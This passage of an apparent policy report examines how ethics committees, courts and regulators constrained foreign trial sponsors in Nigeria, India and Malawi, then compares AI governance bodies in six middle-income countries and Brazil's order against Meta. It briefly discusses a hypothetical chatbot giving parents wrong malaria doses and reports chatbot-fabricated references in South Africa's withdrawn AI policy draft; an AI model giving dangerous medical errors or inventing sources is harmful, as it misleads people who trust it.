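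But delay can't explain all of the changes. Congress could have given Conep a 30-day deadline and a single review without moving it into the ministry. Brazil had already cut a stage of review for COVID-19 trials while leaving Conep where it was. Neither moving the national body nor putting a five-year limit on free drugs obviously made reviews faster. Both changes gave companies or the ministry something that Conep's supporters had tried to keep from them.

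Most likely, the companies had a real grievance about delay, and the reform went further than was needed to address it. Whether Congress meant to punish Conep is unproven, but Conep was certainly easy to remove, because its power to block trials came from the council's resolutions and no act of Congress protected it.

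## Who changed the conduct of foreign trial sponsors in Nigeria, India and Malawi?

In Nigeria and India, journalists, campaigners, governments and courts pressured foreign sponsors after something had gone wrong, and ethics committees gained authority mainly as a result. Without a scandal to prompt it, Malawi's national research ethics committee set its own terms, which foreign researchers have to meet before they can start work.

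### Pfizer's trial in Kano

In 1996 Nigeria had its worst meningitis epidemic on record, which killed at least 12,000 people in six months. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was treating patients in the northern city of Kano with a generic antibiotic that the World Health Organization endorsed. According to *Informed consent* (2013), within six weeks of hearing about the epidemic, the American drug company Pfizer had planned a trial there of its new antibiotic, trovafloxacin, on children.

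About 100 children received trovafloxacin and another 100 received ceftriaxone, the standard treatment. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* reports that five children died in the first group and six in the second. These figures don't suggest that the new drug was deadlier, though a trial of 200 children could miss a real difference.

The main dispute was over consent and approval. According to *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, families said nobody had told them that their children were in a trial or that the same hospital offered effective treatment for free. They also alleged that Pfizer's team left after two weeks without arranging follow-up care. Pfizer has always maintained that parents consented and that the Nigerian government approved the study.

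Even if the government approved the trial, that approval was not an ethics review. *Developing a master of science in health research ethics program* lists the lack of prior approval from an ethics committee among the trial's lapses. The families alleged that a Nigerian official had later backdated an approval letter. Nigeria had set up a national research ethics committee in the early 1980s, but it was dormant by the time of the trial and played no part.

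### From the Washington Post to a settlement

The Washington Post investigated the trial, and Nigeria's health minister appointed a panel to decide whether it was legal. The panel's report called the study an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug", but the report stayed secret until the newspaper revealed this finding in May 2006.

By then families had been suing Pfizer in the United States for almost five years. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners bring claims in American federal courts for violations of international law. Pfizer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009), its request for a Supreme Court hearing, sets out how the cases had gone:

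1. One group of families sued in New York in August 2001, and another sued in Connecticut in November 2002. The courts later joined the cases.
2. A judge dismissed the first case in 2002 on the ground that it belonged in another country's courts, but an appeal court reopened it in 2003.
3. The families lost again in 2005.
4. In January 2009, a divided appeal court let both cases go ahead.

Pfizer argued that the families had not shown that the Nigerian government knew of any failure to obtain consent, and that a company could not be liable under international law without a state's involvement. The US Supreme Court left the appeal court's ruling in place without giving reasons (*Pfizer Inc. v. Abdullahi*, 2010).

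Kano State had meanwhile brought its own civil and criminal cases against Pfizer in Nigeria. It settled them in July 2009, six months after the American appeal ruling. Pfizer denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $35 million to people who could prove they had taken part in the trial, $30 million for health projects that the state would choose, and $10 million for the state's legal costs. The ABA Journal noted that the settlement didn't cover a separate case by Nigeria's federal government.

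The timing suggests that the American ruling strengthened Kano's position, but Pfizer also faced criminal charges in Nigeria, and either could have led it to settle. In both countries the pressure came from courts and prosecutors, too late to affect the drug trial. Families received $175,000 in compensation in 2011, fifteen years after their children fell ill.

Paying compensation over an old trial doesn't show that a company runs new ones differently. To find out, a researcher could compare the consent forms and ethics approvals for Pfizer's African trials before 2001 with those from after 2009. Other drug companies would make a useful comparison, since international standards were also becoming stricter.

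The scandal hurt people outside the trial by increasing suspicion of Western medicine in northern Nigeria before the region's boycott of polio vaccination. It gave people a local reason to believe rumours about foreign drugs, though the boycott had other causes too.

### What Nigeria's new committee can do

According to Princewill and colleagues, Nigeria revived its dormant committee because of the Kano trial. They date the new National Health Research Ethics Committee to 2007, but according to the committee's own code, the health minister inaugurated it in October 2005. An American government research grant supported the consultations on the code.

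Nigeria's National Health Research Ethics Committee has strong formal powers. Its *National Code of Health Research Ethics* (2007) allows it to review national studies and those with more than three Nigerian sites. Ethics committees can suspend a study that breaks the rules or causes unexpected serious harm, and end it if the researchers don't fix the problem. The national committee can also temporarily bar researchers, make them compensate participants, take them to court and publicise their misconduct.

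Two rules matter most for foreign sponsors. Only a qualified researcher based at a registered Nigerian institution may apply for approval, so someone subject to Nigerian law is always responsible. The committee must also report misconduct in international studies to the ethics regulator in the researcher's home country. A report to US regulators, for example, may worry a company that cares little about its reputation in Nigeria.

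The code is less clear about the committee's own authority. The committee's terms of reference only let it recommend discipline to other bodies, but a later section requires it to bar researchers itself. Nigeria's National Health Act of 2014 has since given ethics committees a basis in statute, which makes their decisions harder to challenge.

The committee uses its everyday powers. It registers local ethics committees, whose registrations expire unless they pass an audit every two years. It has issued policies on enrolling children in research and on storing human tissue. A recent trial of reduced COVID-19 vaccine doses needed approval from the committee, the medicines agency and local committees, including one at Kano's health ministry, according to *Safety and immunogenicity of fractional COVID-19 vaccine doses in Nigerian adults*.

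No well-documented case exists of the committee barring a foreign researcher or suing a sponsor. Sponsors may be obeying the rules, or the committee may not be catching those who don't. According to *Statutory Safeguards for Health Research Participants in Nigeria*, unethical research seems to continue despite the code and the 2014 Act. Northern Nigeria, where the scandal happened, still has few ethics committees, and a review can take many months or even a year.

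### India's HPV vaccine project

In 2009 PATH, a US health non-profit, began a project with the government's Indian Council of Medical Research. They gave girls in the states of Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, to learn how India might introduce it nationally. The council also writes India's ethical guidelines for medical research, so it was running a project that it might otherwise have judged.

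That October, campaigners, academics and other experts sent the government a memorandum questioning the vaccine's safety, effectiveness and cost. The deaths of several girls in the project attracted wide attention. The government suspended the project in April 2010, on the day it received a second memorandum, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*.

That paper reports four deaths, while *Vaccine efficacy against persistent human papillomavirus (HPV) 16/18 infection at 10 years* reports seven. *Vaccines against human papillomavirus in low and middle income countries* reports that the official inquiry found the vaccine had caused none of the deaths.

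The critics were therefore probably wrong about the deaths, but they had a better case on ethics. In August 2013 a parliamentary committee reported that PATH had violated Indian rules, including those on consent. It accused the medical research council of serving the vaccine makers' interests instead of upholding ethical standards, and objected that the council had agreed to work with PATH before India had licensed the vaccine. If the committee was right, the council had a conflict of interest from the start, even though it was the body best placed to protect the girls.

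The government's order also stopped studies unconnected to PATH. One trial was meant to compare two and three doses of the vaccine in 20,000 girls, and 17,729 had received at least one dose when it had to stop. The researchers turned it into a long-term follow-up study. Because some girls had received only one dose, the study produced ten-year results on a single dose, which the researchers had not planned to test.

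### Why did trials in India decline?

A parliamentary committee had also criticised the drug regulator in a May 2012 report. The committee found the agency understaffed and short of resources, and wrote of "collusion" with drug companies, according to *Ethics Standards (HRPP) and Public Partnership (PARTAKE) to Address Clinical Research Concerns*.

The Supreme Court became involved because of Swasthya Adhikar Manch, a health rights group that had documented trials in the state of Madhya Pradesh where participants had not properly consented or had received too little compensation for injuries. The group asked for an investigation of about 400 trials conducted between 2007 and 2012. In 2013 the court briefly halted approvals of new trials, and that September it called for stricter controls, according to *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India*.

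New rules that year required ethics committees to register and researchers to record the consent discussion on video. They also made sponsors compensate participants, including those who had received a placebo, if an experimental drug failed to have its intended effect. Video recordings help to show whether a patient understood the trial. The compensation rule is much harder to defend, because researchers run trials to find out whether a drug works.

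The number of approved global trials had risen steeply before it fell. Saravanan, in *An ethnomethodological approach to examine exploitation in the context of capacity*, gives these figures:

| Year | Approved global trials | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 65 | – |
| 2009 | 391 | Up 502% |
| 2010 | 500 | Up 28% |
| 2011 | 325 | Down 35% |
| 2012 | 262 | Down 19% |

The sixfold rise in 2009 is so large that a change in counting may explain part of it. *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research* reports that approvals fell further in 2013 and attributes the decline to the scandals and their aftermath.

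Approvals fell by almost half between 2010 and 2012, so the court and the 2013 rules, which many people blame for driving trials away, can't have started the decline. Unclear rules and slow decisions had already been putting sponsors off. Bad publicity may have made officials more cautious, or companies may have expected tougher rules. The court probably made the decline worse.

Some sponsors, both Indian and foreign, moved trials to other countries. Others may only have waited, but the figures end in 2013, so they can't show who came back. Yearly approvals since then, with foreign and Indian sponsors listed separately, would show this.

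India adjusted its trial rules in 2016 and replaced them in 2019. *Issues, challenges, and the way forward in conducting clinical trials among neonates* explains that under the 2019 rules, academic researchers who test a new use for an approved drug need only an ethics committee's permission, and the regulator must decide faster on drugs discovered and developed in India. Neither change does much for a foreign company testing its own new drug, so the reform is weak evidence that foreign sponsors returned. The reform also gave hospital ethics committees more power, and Shetty, Aithal and colleagues (2024) call their new role "quasi-regulatory" in *Academic Clinical Trials Submitted to an Institutional Ethics Committee*.

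The vaccine scare may have done more damage than the loss of trials. By 2024, fewer than 1% of Indian girls had received even one dose of HPV vaccine, and the national programme was still being planned. About a quarter of the world's deaths from cervical cancer occur in India (Mehrotra, Hariprasad and colleagues, 2017, *Stemming the Wave of Cervical Cancer*). India was also developing its own vaccine, so the suspension doesn't explain the whole delay, but better consent procedures in 2009 might have shortened it.

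### Malawi's charge on research budgets

Malawi, a low-income country, charges researchers 10% of a study's budget. The charge also applies to studies with Malawian funding, but it matters to foreign funders because several research programmes with foreign partners work there. One of them, the Malawi-Liverpool Wellcome Trust, is affiliated to the University of Malawi's College of Medicine, according to *Malaria research in Malawi from 1984 to 2016*.

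The National Health Sciences Research Committee, which reviews health studies for the government, has defended the charge in a press release. The money pays for meetings, inspections, members' training and "tracking down of illegal studies". The committee says some committees in developed countries charge as much as 45%, although it probably means universities' general overheads. It tells researchers who won't comply that they are free to go to another country. The press release's combative tone suggests that some researchers had complained.

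The charge is now part of binding regulations, which the government published in May 2026 with the National Commission for Science and Technology's *Science and Technology (Prescribed Activities) Order, 2026* (2026). Researchers need a licence from the commission, which oversees research for the state and can suspend or revoke the licence if they break its conditions. They must pay the 10% before they receive ethics approval, which makes the charge easy to enforce. A team could avoid the charge by starting without approval, but it would be working illegally and would struggle to publish its results.

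Master's students pay only a small application fee to the national committee. Kamuzu University of Health Sciences charges its own 10% overhead fee, but applicants can ask for a waiver, according to the ethics committee's checklist (KUREC, 2026).

The charge creates a serious conflict of interest. A foreign team with a $2 million budget pays $150 when it applies and most of the $200,000 charge only if the study is approved, so the system loses almost the whole sum if it refuses. Pakistan's fees are much smaller and don't depend on the size of the budget. Malawi could remove the incentive to approve studies by charging for the review in advance, whatever the outcome, or by paying the money into the general treasury and giving the committee a fixed budget.

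Other rules make the committee harder to influence. The National Commission for Science and Technology's *National Policy Measures and Requirements for the Improvement of Health Research Co-ordination* (2012) bars directors and owners of research projects from membership. It also reserves vaccine trials, human genetic studies and studies at several centres for the national committee, so their sponsors can't turn to a more lenient committee at a university.

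### Limits on exporting samples

Malawi allows researchers to send human samples abroad only when the necessary technology is not available in the country and can't be imported, or when a foreign laboratory has to confirm results or check their quality. The 2007 policy, summarised in *National ethics guidance in Sub-Saharan Africa on the collection and use*, requires a written agreement that explains why the export is necessary, states how long the foreign laboratory will keep the samples, and names a local professional who will be responsible for the testing.

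The rule gives foreign researchers a reason to bring equipment and training to Malawi, and makes it harder for them to collect blood from poor patients and take it home to do all the interesting research there. Several other African countries also require national approval to export samples.

Malawi's ethics committees apply a stricter rule, according to *Is it ethical to prevent secondary use of stored biological samples*. They forbid researchers to store samples for future studies that they can't yet specify, even if participants agree. The paper argues that this ban harms the country. It cites old samples from Karonga, in northern Malawi, which showed that HIV was already there in 1982. If the ban had been in force then, researchers might not have had those samples to test.

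Under the 2026 regulations, a sample licence lasts five years and covers "prospective or retrospective" studies that an ethics committee has approved, so a new committee decision might allow researchers to reuse old samples. But the regulations don't explicitly lift the ban, and committees could keep applying it.

### A quieter case: ten dollars a visit

In November 2017, Malawi's national committee told all health researchers to pay participants the equivalent of $10 for each scheduled visit. No court or newspaper had forced the committee to act, and its order applied to some of the richest foreign research programmes in the country.

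*Compensation of subjects for participation in biomedical research in resource* reports that researchers objected because the committee had not explained the $10 figure or how to apply it. Students with no funding couldn't afford to pay it. Others feared that it would tempt people to ignore the risks, because more than three quarters of Malawians lived on less than $1.25 a day.

The programmes negotiated, though they could have ignored the order or threatened to leave. *A Malawi guideline for research study participant remuneration* (Gordon, Chinula et al., 2018) proposed tables for working out how much to pay participants and for what. Researchers from programmes linked to Liverpool, North Carolina and Johns Hopkins helped write it, as did members of both of Malawi's health research ethics committees.

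This is good evidence that an ethics committee can get foreign researchers to discuss terms they hadn't chosen. It is weaker evidence that participants received more money, because the new guideline did not take effect immediately. *Conflicting perspectives on what constitutes fair compensation and benefits among research stakeholders* adds that nobody had asked the communities hosting the research what they considered fair.

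### Where the power came from

In all three countries, effective pressure came from an institution with legal power over something the sponsor needed. Pfizer couldn't ignore a court in New York. PATH needed the Indian government's permission to continue, and researchers in Malawi need approval before they can enrol anyone. Newspapers and campaigners exposed the problems in Nigeria and India, but courts or ministers still had to act.

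Ethics committees mostly contributed rules and routine checks. These can protect people before a trial starts, while a committee can still have the consent form changed or refuse the study. Litigation came too late to do this for the Kano families, who said they had never been given a choice about taking part and who waited fifteen years for compensation.

Under strict oversight, researchers in northern Nigeria wait months for a decision, India lost trials, and Malawi gives up research on stored samples. Weak oversight also did harm, because the scandals in Kano and India made people distrust vaccines that could have saved their lives.

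Famous cases make ethics committees look worse than they are, because a trial becomes a scandal when a committee is absent or fails, and newspapers don't report that a sponsor corrected its consent form. A fairer test would be to pick foreign-sponsored studies at random from a national committee's files and compare each protocol as first submitted with the version the committee approved. If sponsors often added insurance, better treatment for the comparison group or a longer supply of the drug at the committee's request, then committees have changed far more trials than one would guess from the lawsuits.

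## What AI ethics bodies do middle-income countries have, and what can they do?

In Vietnam, Kazakhstan, India, Egypt and Brazil, the main public bodies for AI are ministries, councils under political leaders and a data protection authority. None of these is an independent ethics council. South Africa's government proposed an AI ethics board as part of a wider policy in April 2026, but withdrew the policy sixteen days later because its reference list included sources that didn't exist.

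### What UNESCO asks of governments

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Like the 2005 bioethics declaration, it isn't binding. It recommends that governments assess the ethical impact of AI systems, investigate harm and provide redress. It also recommends that oversight authorities monitor the effects of AI that governments buy for sensitive work such as policing or welfare.

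The Recommendation is much vaguer about ethics bodies than the bioethics declaration, which called on states to establish committees and listed four functions for them. The Recommendation mentions national commissions for AI ethics only near the end, saying they "can be important instruments", and suggests an ethics commission as one of several ways to monitor policy. A government could follow the Recommendation closely without creating an AI ethics council, for example by giving the work to its data protection authority.

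Under UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a company from a country with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when it exports to countries that may have none, and should also obey the host country's laws. Frontier developers have little reason to feel bound by this. The United States, where most of them are based, was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

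### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO helps governments to apply the Recommendation through readiness assessments, which it launched in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out the usual steps, which each country can adapt:

1. UNESCO secures support from senior politicians and forms a national team. Ideally this includes UNESCO staff, officials from several ministries, academics, civil society and a representative of the private sector.
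2. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the work and puts together the team's findings.
3. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and they agree on a plan.
4. The team may meet halfway through to discuss missing information.
5. A wider group comments on the draft report at a final workshop.
6. UNESCO publishes the report, with a roadmap that suggests which institutions the country should build or strengthen.

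Much of this repeats UNESCO's method for bioethics committees. Both methods begin with a review of a country's laws and experts, involve its national commission for UNESCO, and include training and an agreed plan. But the bioethics programme supported a new committee for three years, whereas a readiness assessment ends with a report, and a government that wants UNESCO to check its progress later has to ask. Bioethics committees rarely heard from UNESCO after their training, and the same could easily happen to AI councils under the new method.

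The questionnaire is better than the old bioethics indicators, which mostly counted committees. It asks whether a country's AI strategy has a budget, whether anyone has assessed the results, and whether companies' AI services tend to be produced domestically or imported. But its question about an ethics commission is only whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation by setting one up "or through other measures", so a government can answer yes without having done anything.

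UNESCO was already doing this work with more than fifty countries when it published Chile's assessment, whereas its bioethics programme helped set up committees in eighteen. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, was UNESCO's partner for the assessments of Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco.

Some assessments come too late to shape a country's main AI law. AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's assessment began in May 2026, which was four months after its law took effect. The assessment may still influence how officials apply the law, or lead to amendments.

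### Six countries compared

| Country | Main body | Kind of body | Legal basis and status | Who leads it or appoints its members | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ministry acting as regulator | AI law, in force since March 2026 | The government | Receives notices before launch; state agencies can require suspension or recall |
| Kazakhstan | Council for the Development of AI | Coordinating council | Under the president; first met in October 2025 | The president leads it | Appears to be advisory; the AI ministry oversees the AI law |
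| South Africa | National AI Commission and AI Ethics Board | Proposed bodies | Draft policy, withdrawn in 2026 | Unclear | None |
| India | AI Governance Group | Coordinating body | Proposed in government guidelines, November 2025 | The government | None of its own under the guidelines |
| Egypt | National Council for AI | Ministerial coordinating council | Prime minister's decree, 2019 | The communications minister chairs it | Sets strategy and issues guidance |
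| Brazil | National Data Protection Authority | Regulator | Data protection law, 2018 | The president nominates directors and the Senate approves them | Binding orders about personal data |

It is unclear how much most of these bodies spend on AI or how many people they assign to it. That doesn't mean they do nothing, since a ministry can assign dozens of officials to AI without giving them a separate budget line.

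### Vietnam gives the power to a ministry

Vietnam's law comes closest to giving the state the kind of control over AI that it has over clinical trials. It applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in the country, according to the government news service's translation (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Providers must classify each system as high, medium or low risk before launching it. They must notify the science ministry of any medium- or high-risk system.

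A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, before anyone can use it. A registered outside body must check some systems, and providers can check the rest themselves or hire such a body. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reports that the government put 46 systems on its high-risk list in July.

After an AI system launches, officials can inspect it and suspend its use if the provider classified it dishonestly. If it causes or threatens serious harm, they can demand that the provider suspend it, recall it or have it reassessed.

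The law would help with the chatbot that gives parents the wrong malaria dose. If the error counts as a serious incident, the developer, the provider, and the organisations and people who use the system must all notify the authorities. A national body would then be much more likely to learn of the problem in time. But someone has to notice the error before it can be reported, and a parent who trusts the chatbot won't notice it.

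The chatbot might also reach the public without the ministry knowing. Providers classify their own systems, and the medium-risk category covers those that could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. A developer could argue that a clearly labelled chatbot confuses nobody and is therefore low-risk, so the developer doesn't have to notify the ministry. Officials could reply that wrong drug doses can seriously harm people's health, which would make the system high-risk. The classification would depend on the government's detailed criteria.

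Many of the duties also fall on a local company instead of the foreign developer. The law defines the provider as whoever offers a system under its own name or brand, even if someone else developed it. A frontier developer is the provider of its own app, but if a Vietnamese health company builds a service on the developer's paid programming interface, the health company is the provider and must classify the service and notify the ministry. The developer still has duties if there is a serious incident, but the local company is responsible for the risks of a model it may know little about. The same applies to a company that downloads a foreign model's weights and uses them to sell a service under its own brand.

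The authorities can require the provider of a high-risk system to explain the system's purpose, how it works in general terms, what kinds of data go into it and how the company controls the risks. The provider doesn't have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms, the model's parameters or business secrets. These exemptions matter little for the malaria error, because an official can type in a hundred questions about doses and check the answers, but they matter more for problems that are harder to see from outside, such as a rare failure that the company found in its own tests and regards as a business secret.

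There has been little time to see how the law works in practice. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), most providers and deployers of existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. The malaria chatbot could therefore have another nine months before the main duties apply.

The ethics chapter of Vietnam's AI law opens with a national framework of principles, including safety, human rights and fairness, according to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The framework can guide officials, but the same law commits their government to making AI a driver of economic growth. Brazil's National Health Council objected to a similar combination of roles when the country's government put research ethics under an office that promotes science and industry.

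### South Africa's ethics board disappeared with a draft

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft AI policy in March 2026, and the communications department published it for comment on 10 April. The draft proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an insurance fund similar to the state fund for road accident victims, according to acts.co.za's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026). The department called the draft a work in progress and "a point of departure", according to UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

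Then the news site News24 discovered that at least six of the draft's 67 references cited academic sources that did not exist. They were fabrications of the kind that chatbots produce, which suggests that whoever compiled the draft had used AI without checking the results. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said this had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He announced the withdrawal on 26 April. ITWeb (2026) reports that the formal notice is dated 12 June, two days after the deadline for public comments.

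The ethics board might not have had much power anyway. Baker McKenzie (2026) had reported in February that the government wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors, with no single AI regulator. If so, the board would probably have had to persuade those regulators to act. A policy also can't give a body the power to fine or block a company, because that power normally requires an act of parliament.

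*Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National* (2026), an editorial in the *South African Journal of Bioethics and Law*, notes that the draft strongly supported AI research at public universities, including work on local languages and health data. A council would need this kind of research to judge foreign systems independently. For example, it would need researchers who can test how well a foreign chatbot gives medical advice in isiZulu, though they could start that work without a council.

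The new draft of South Africa's AI policy is running late. It should go to cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). Members of parliament know little about the draft's contents. In November, the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026). The committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI law, which could give an ethics board more security than a policy can. However, Chile's bioethics commission has had a legal basis since 2006 and still has no members.

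### Councils under presidents and ministers

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev chaired the first meeting of Kazakhstan's Council for the Development of AI on 1 October 2025. He said the country couldn't withstand global competition without AI, according to the presidency's own account, Akorda's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the first meeting of the Council for the* (2025). Astana Hub, a state-backed technology park, quotes his plan for an international advisory board on AI "under my leadership", with engineers, researchers and entrepreneurs as members. The council may be that board under a different name.

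A council like this has a large advantage over most bioethics committees because the person it advises can act on its advice immediately. But it is badly placed to give that person unwelcome advice. If Tokayev wanted a contract with a foreign developer, a member with ethical objections would have to raise them in a meeting that Tokayev was chairing, at a council whose purpose is to develop AI.

The legal powers lie with a ministry and other government agencies. Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025 and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). The law refers to an "authorized body", which Legal 500 identifies as the Ministry of AI and Digital Development. Government agencies draw up lists of trusted high-risk systems for their own industries, and the ministry decides how they publish them. These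 lists seem to work more like a recommendation than a licence. It is unclear what happens to a foreign company that doesn't apply to be listed.

Egypt's prime minister created the National Council for AI by decree in 2019, and the communications minister chairs it. It has had time to produce more than the newer bodies, including national strategies and, in 2023, a charter for responsible AI. But foreign developers can ignore the charter's principles unless a regulator or a government contract requires them to comply.

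India's government decided against a general AI law for now. Its guidelines of November 2025 proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, with an expert committee to advise it. Existing regulators would keep their powers. India's readiness report followed in February 2026 and drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether any of their suggestions changed the government's plans.

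Brazil's data protection authority can issue binding orders when an AI company handles Brazilians' personal data, although it is not an ethics body and was not originally an AI body. An AI bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 would have it coordinate the other regulators that deal with AI. Its powers come from an act of Congress, which protects it better than a council's resolution protected Conep. But those powers don't obviously cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice without misusing anyone's data.

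### How many seats do companies have?

Brazil has the clearest rule on business representation. Its data protection law gives business five of the 23 seats (22%) on the council that advises the data protection authority. Three are for employers' confederations and two are for businesses that process data. The law doesn't reserve any seats for foreign developers, but associations of technology companies often have foreign firms as members.

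Kazakhstan's president promised seats for entrepreneurs but did not say how many. UNESCO's model team for a readiness assessment has one private-sector representative, and its instructions don't specify whether that person may work for a foreign developer or must declare any interests. It is also unclear whether members of the Kazakh and Egyptian councils must declare their interests.

Counting the seats held by foreign companies would miss their local partners. A national phone operator might sell its customers subscriptions to a foreign chatbot. Its chief executive could sit on an AI council as a representative of local business, but lose money if the council recommended restricting the chatbot. A useful declaration of interests would therefore cover resale agreements, free computing credits, research grants and consulting work, as well as jobs and shares. Some members of Inaep, Brazil's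 new research ethics body, wanted to question candidates about such ties, and an AI council could do the same.

Organisations that help produce an assessment can have conflicts of interest, just as members can. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for developing AI, worked with UNESCO on India's readiness report, with support from the McGovern Foundation, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The implementing partner was a law firm, Ikigai Law. A programme that promotes AI has an interest in a favourable assessment, and law firms that specialise in technology tend to have technology companies as clients. This doesn't show that anyone biased the findings, but readers could judge the report better if the firm named any AI developers it represents.

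In Kazakhstan, an owner who wants an AI system on a list of trusted systems must have it audited under a contract between the client and the auditor. The owner presumably chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to please the owner to be hired again. Ethics committees that depend on review fees have a similar incentive. Vietnam's law requires assessors to be independent and puts them under regular state supervision, which should help, but the companies they assess can still be their customers.

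None of this amounts to capture. No AI council in these six countries has been documented changing its advice to suit a developer, though most of the bodies are so new that they have given little advice.

### When bioethics committees take up AI

France has the best example of a bioethics committee whose advice on AI matches a later law. In 2018 its committee, the CCNE, recommended that patients be told in advance if AI would play a part in their care. Under the bioethics law of August 2021, health professionals who use a medical device with an algorithm trained on large amounts of data must make sure that the patient knows.

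The CCNE's formal role in revising the bioethics laws made it well placed to influence this one. Still, the match doesn't prove that its advice shaped the law, since French experts in health law were calling for similar safeguards at the time. The health ministry's plans from before the opinion would help show whether it did. The rule applies to doctors and other health professionals, so a foreign company that offers a chatbot directly to patients has no duty under it.

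The CCNE's joint opinion on brain devices, from April 2026, is too recent to judge.

In middle-income countries, bodies that oversee research have done some of the work of AI ethics bodies. The Indian Council of Medical Research published ethical guidelines for AI in health care and biomedical research in 2023. Researchers and hospital ethics committees already use the council's general guidelines, though it isn't a national bioethics committee. Inaep, another research oversight body, has a tool for assessing studies that use AI.

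Review by research ethics committees may be a more promising route than an opinion addressed to ministers, at least in medicine. UNESCO's Recommendation says a research ethics committee should review health AI before clinical use where necessary. If a foreign developer wants to test a diagnostic system on patients in an Indian hospital, the hospital's committee can refuse or ask for changes, as it can with a drug trial. But no committee reviews the answer a mother gets when she asks a chatbot about her child's fever, because she isn't taking part in a study.

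### Better powers, less independence

The AI bodies start with some advantages over the bioethics committees. Vietnam and Brazil have put binding powers into statute, whereas most bioethics committees can only advise. Ministries also have salaried officials and permanent offices, while bioethics committees often have only a couple of staff. Some committees have lacked members because governments didn't appoint any, but a science ministry is unlikely to disappear for that reason.

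It could still lack people who understand frontier models. The bioethics committees' staff shortages were partly due to a lack of particular skills, and AI specialists are expensive to hire. Vietnam's notification system will achieve little if nobody at the ministry can judge whether a risk classification was done carefully.

The AI bodies look less independent than the bioethics committees. Governments appoint the chairs of about half of those committees, but Kazakhstan's president and an Egyptian minister lead their countries' AI councils. Brazil's authority is better protected because its directors need the Senate's approval and serve fixed terms.

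It is too early to compare fairly what the two kinds of body produce. An advisory committee publishes opinions, while a regulator mostly produces orders, inspections and private warnings. Vietnam may eventually provide better evidence than the bioethics committees have. Its law creates a public portal for conformity results and penalties, with exceptions for state and business secrets. If the portal names the providers and describes what officials asked them to fix, anyone will be able to count how often officials found fault with a foreign company's system and check whether the company changed it.

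## What has made foreign AI developers change course in middle-income countries?

Foreign AI companies have changed course in middle-income countries mainly when a public authority could order them to stop a practice or cut off their service. Brazil's data protection authority issued such an order to Meta in 2024. In January 2026, authorities in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off access to xAI's chatbot, Grok. The companies responded within weeks, but most of their concessions were small or hard to check. There is no sign that an AI ethics council took part in any of these cases.

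### Brazil's order to Meta

Meta changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June 2024 it could train AI on Brazilians' public posts. That same day, the consumer group Idec complained to Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), consumer secretariat and competition authority in *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024). On 2 July, the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the training or pay 50,000 reais a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*.

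The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the authority's reasons. Meta relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use people's data without consent if they could reasonably expect the use. Someone who posted family photos years ago could hardly have expected Meta to train AI on them. Public posts can also reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law doesn't allow companies to use such data on the ground of legitimate interests.

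The ANPD also objected that Meta treated Brazilians worse than Europeans. Meta had told European users about the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians had to find it on a policy page and then go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The authority refused on 10 July because Meta had not said when it would make the improvements it had promised, but it gave the company five more working days to prove that it had stopped. Notebookcheck reported that Meta then suspended AI features already available in Brazil.

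On 30 August, 59 days after the order, the ANPD let the training resume under a plan Meta had proposed. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the training started, and to make the opt-out form easier to reach, including for people without an account. It promised to disguise people's identities in the training data. It still couldn't use data from anyone under 18.

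Much of this took Meta little effort, because it already notified Europeans and gave them an easier way to opt out. The exclusion of minors was a bigger concession, but the ANPD didn't explain in its decision how Meta would carry it out. Photos of children on their parents' accounts, for example, would be hard to exclude. It is also unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' posts before the order, and what would happen to that data if it had.

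The risk of openly defying the regulator in a country where Facebook had 102 million active users probably persuaded Meta more than the daily fine did. A whole year of the fine would have cost 18.25 million reais, or a little over $3 million at the time, which Meta could easily have paid.

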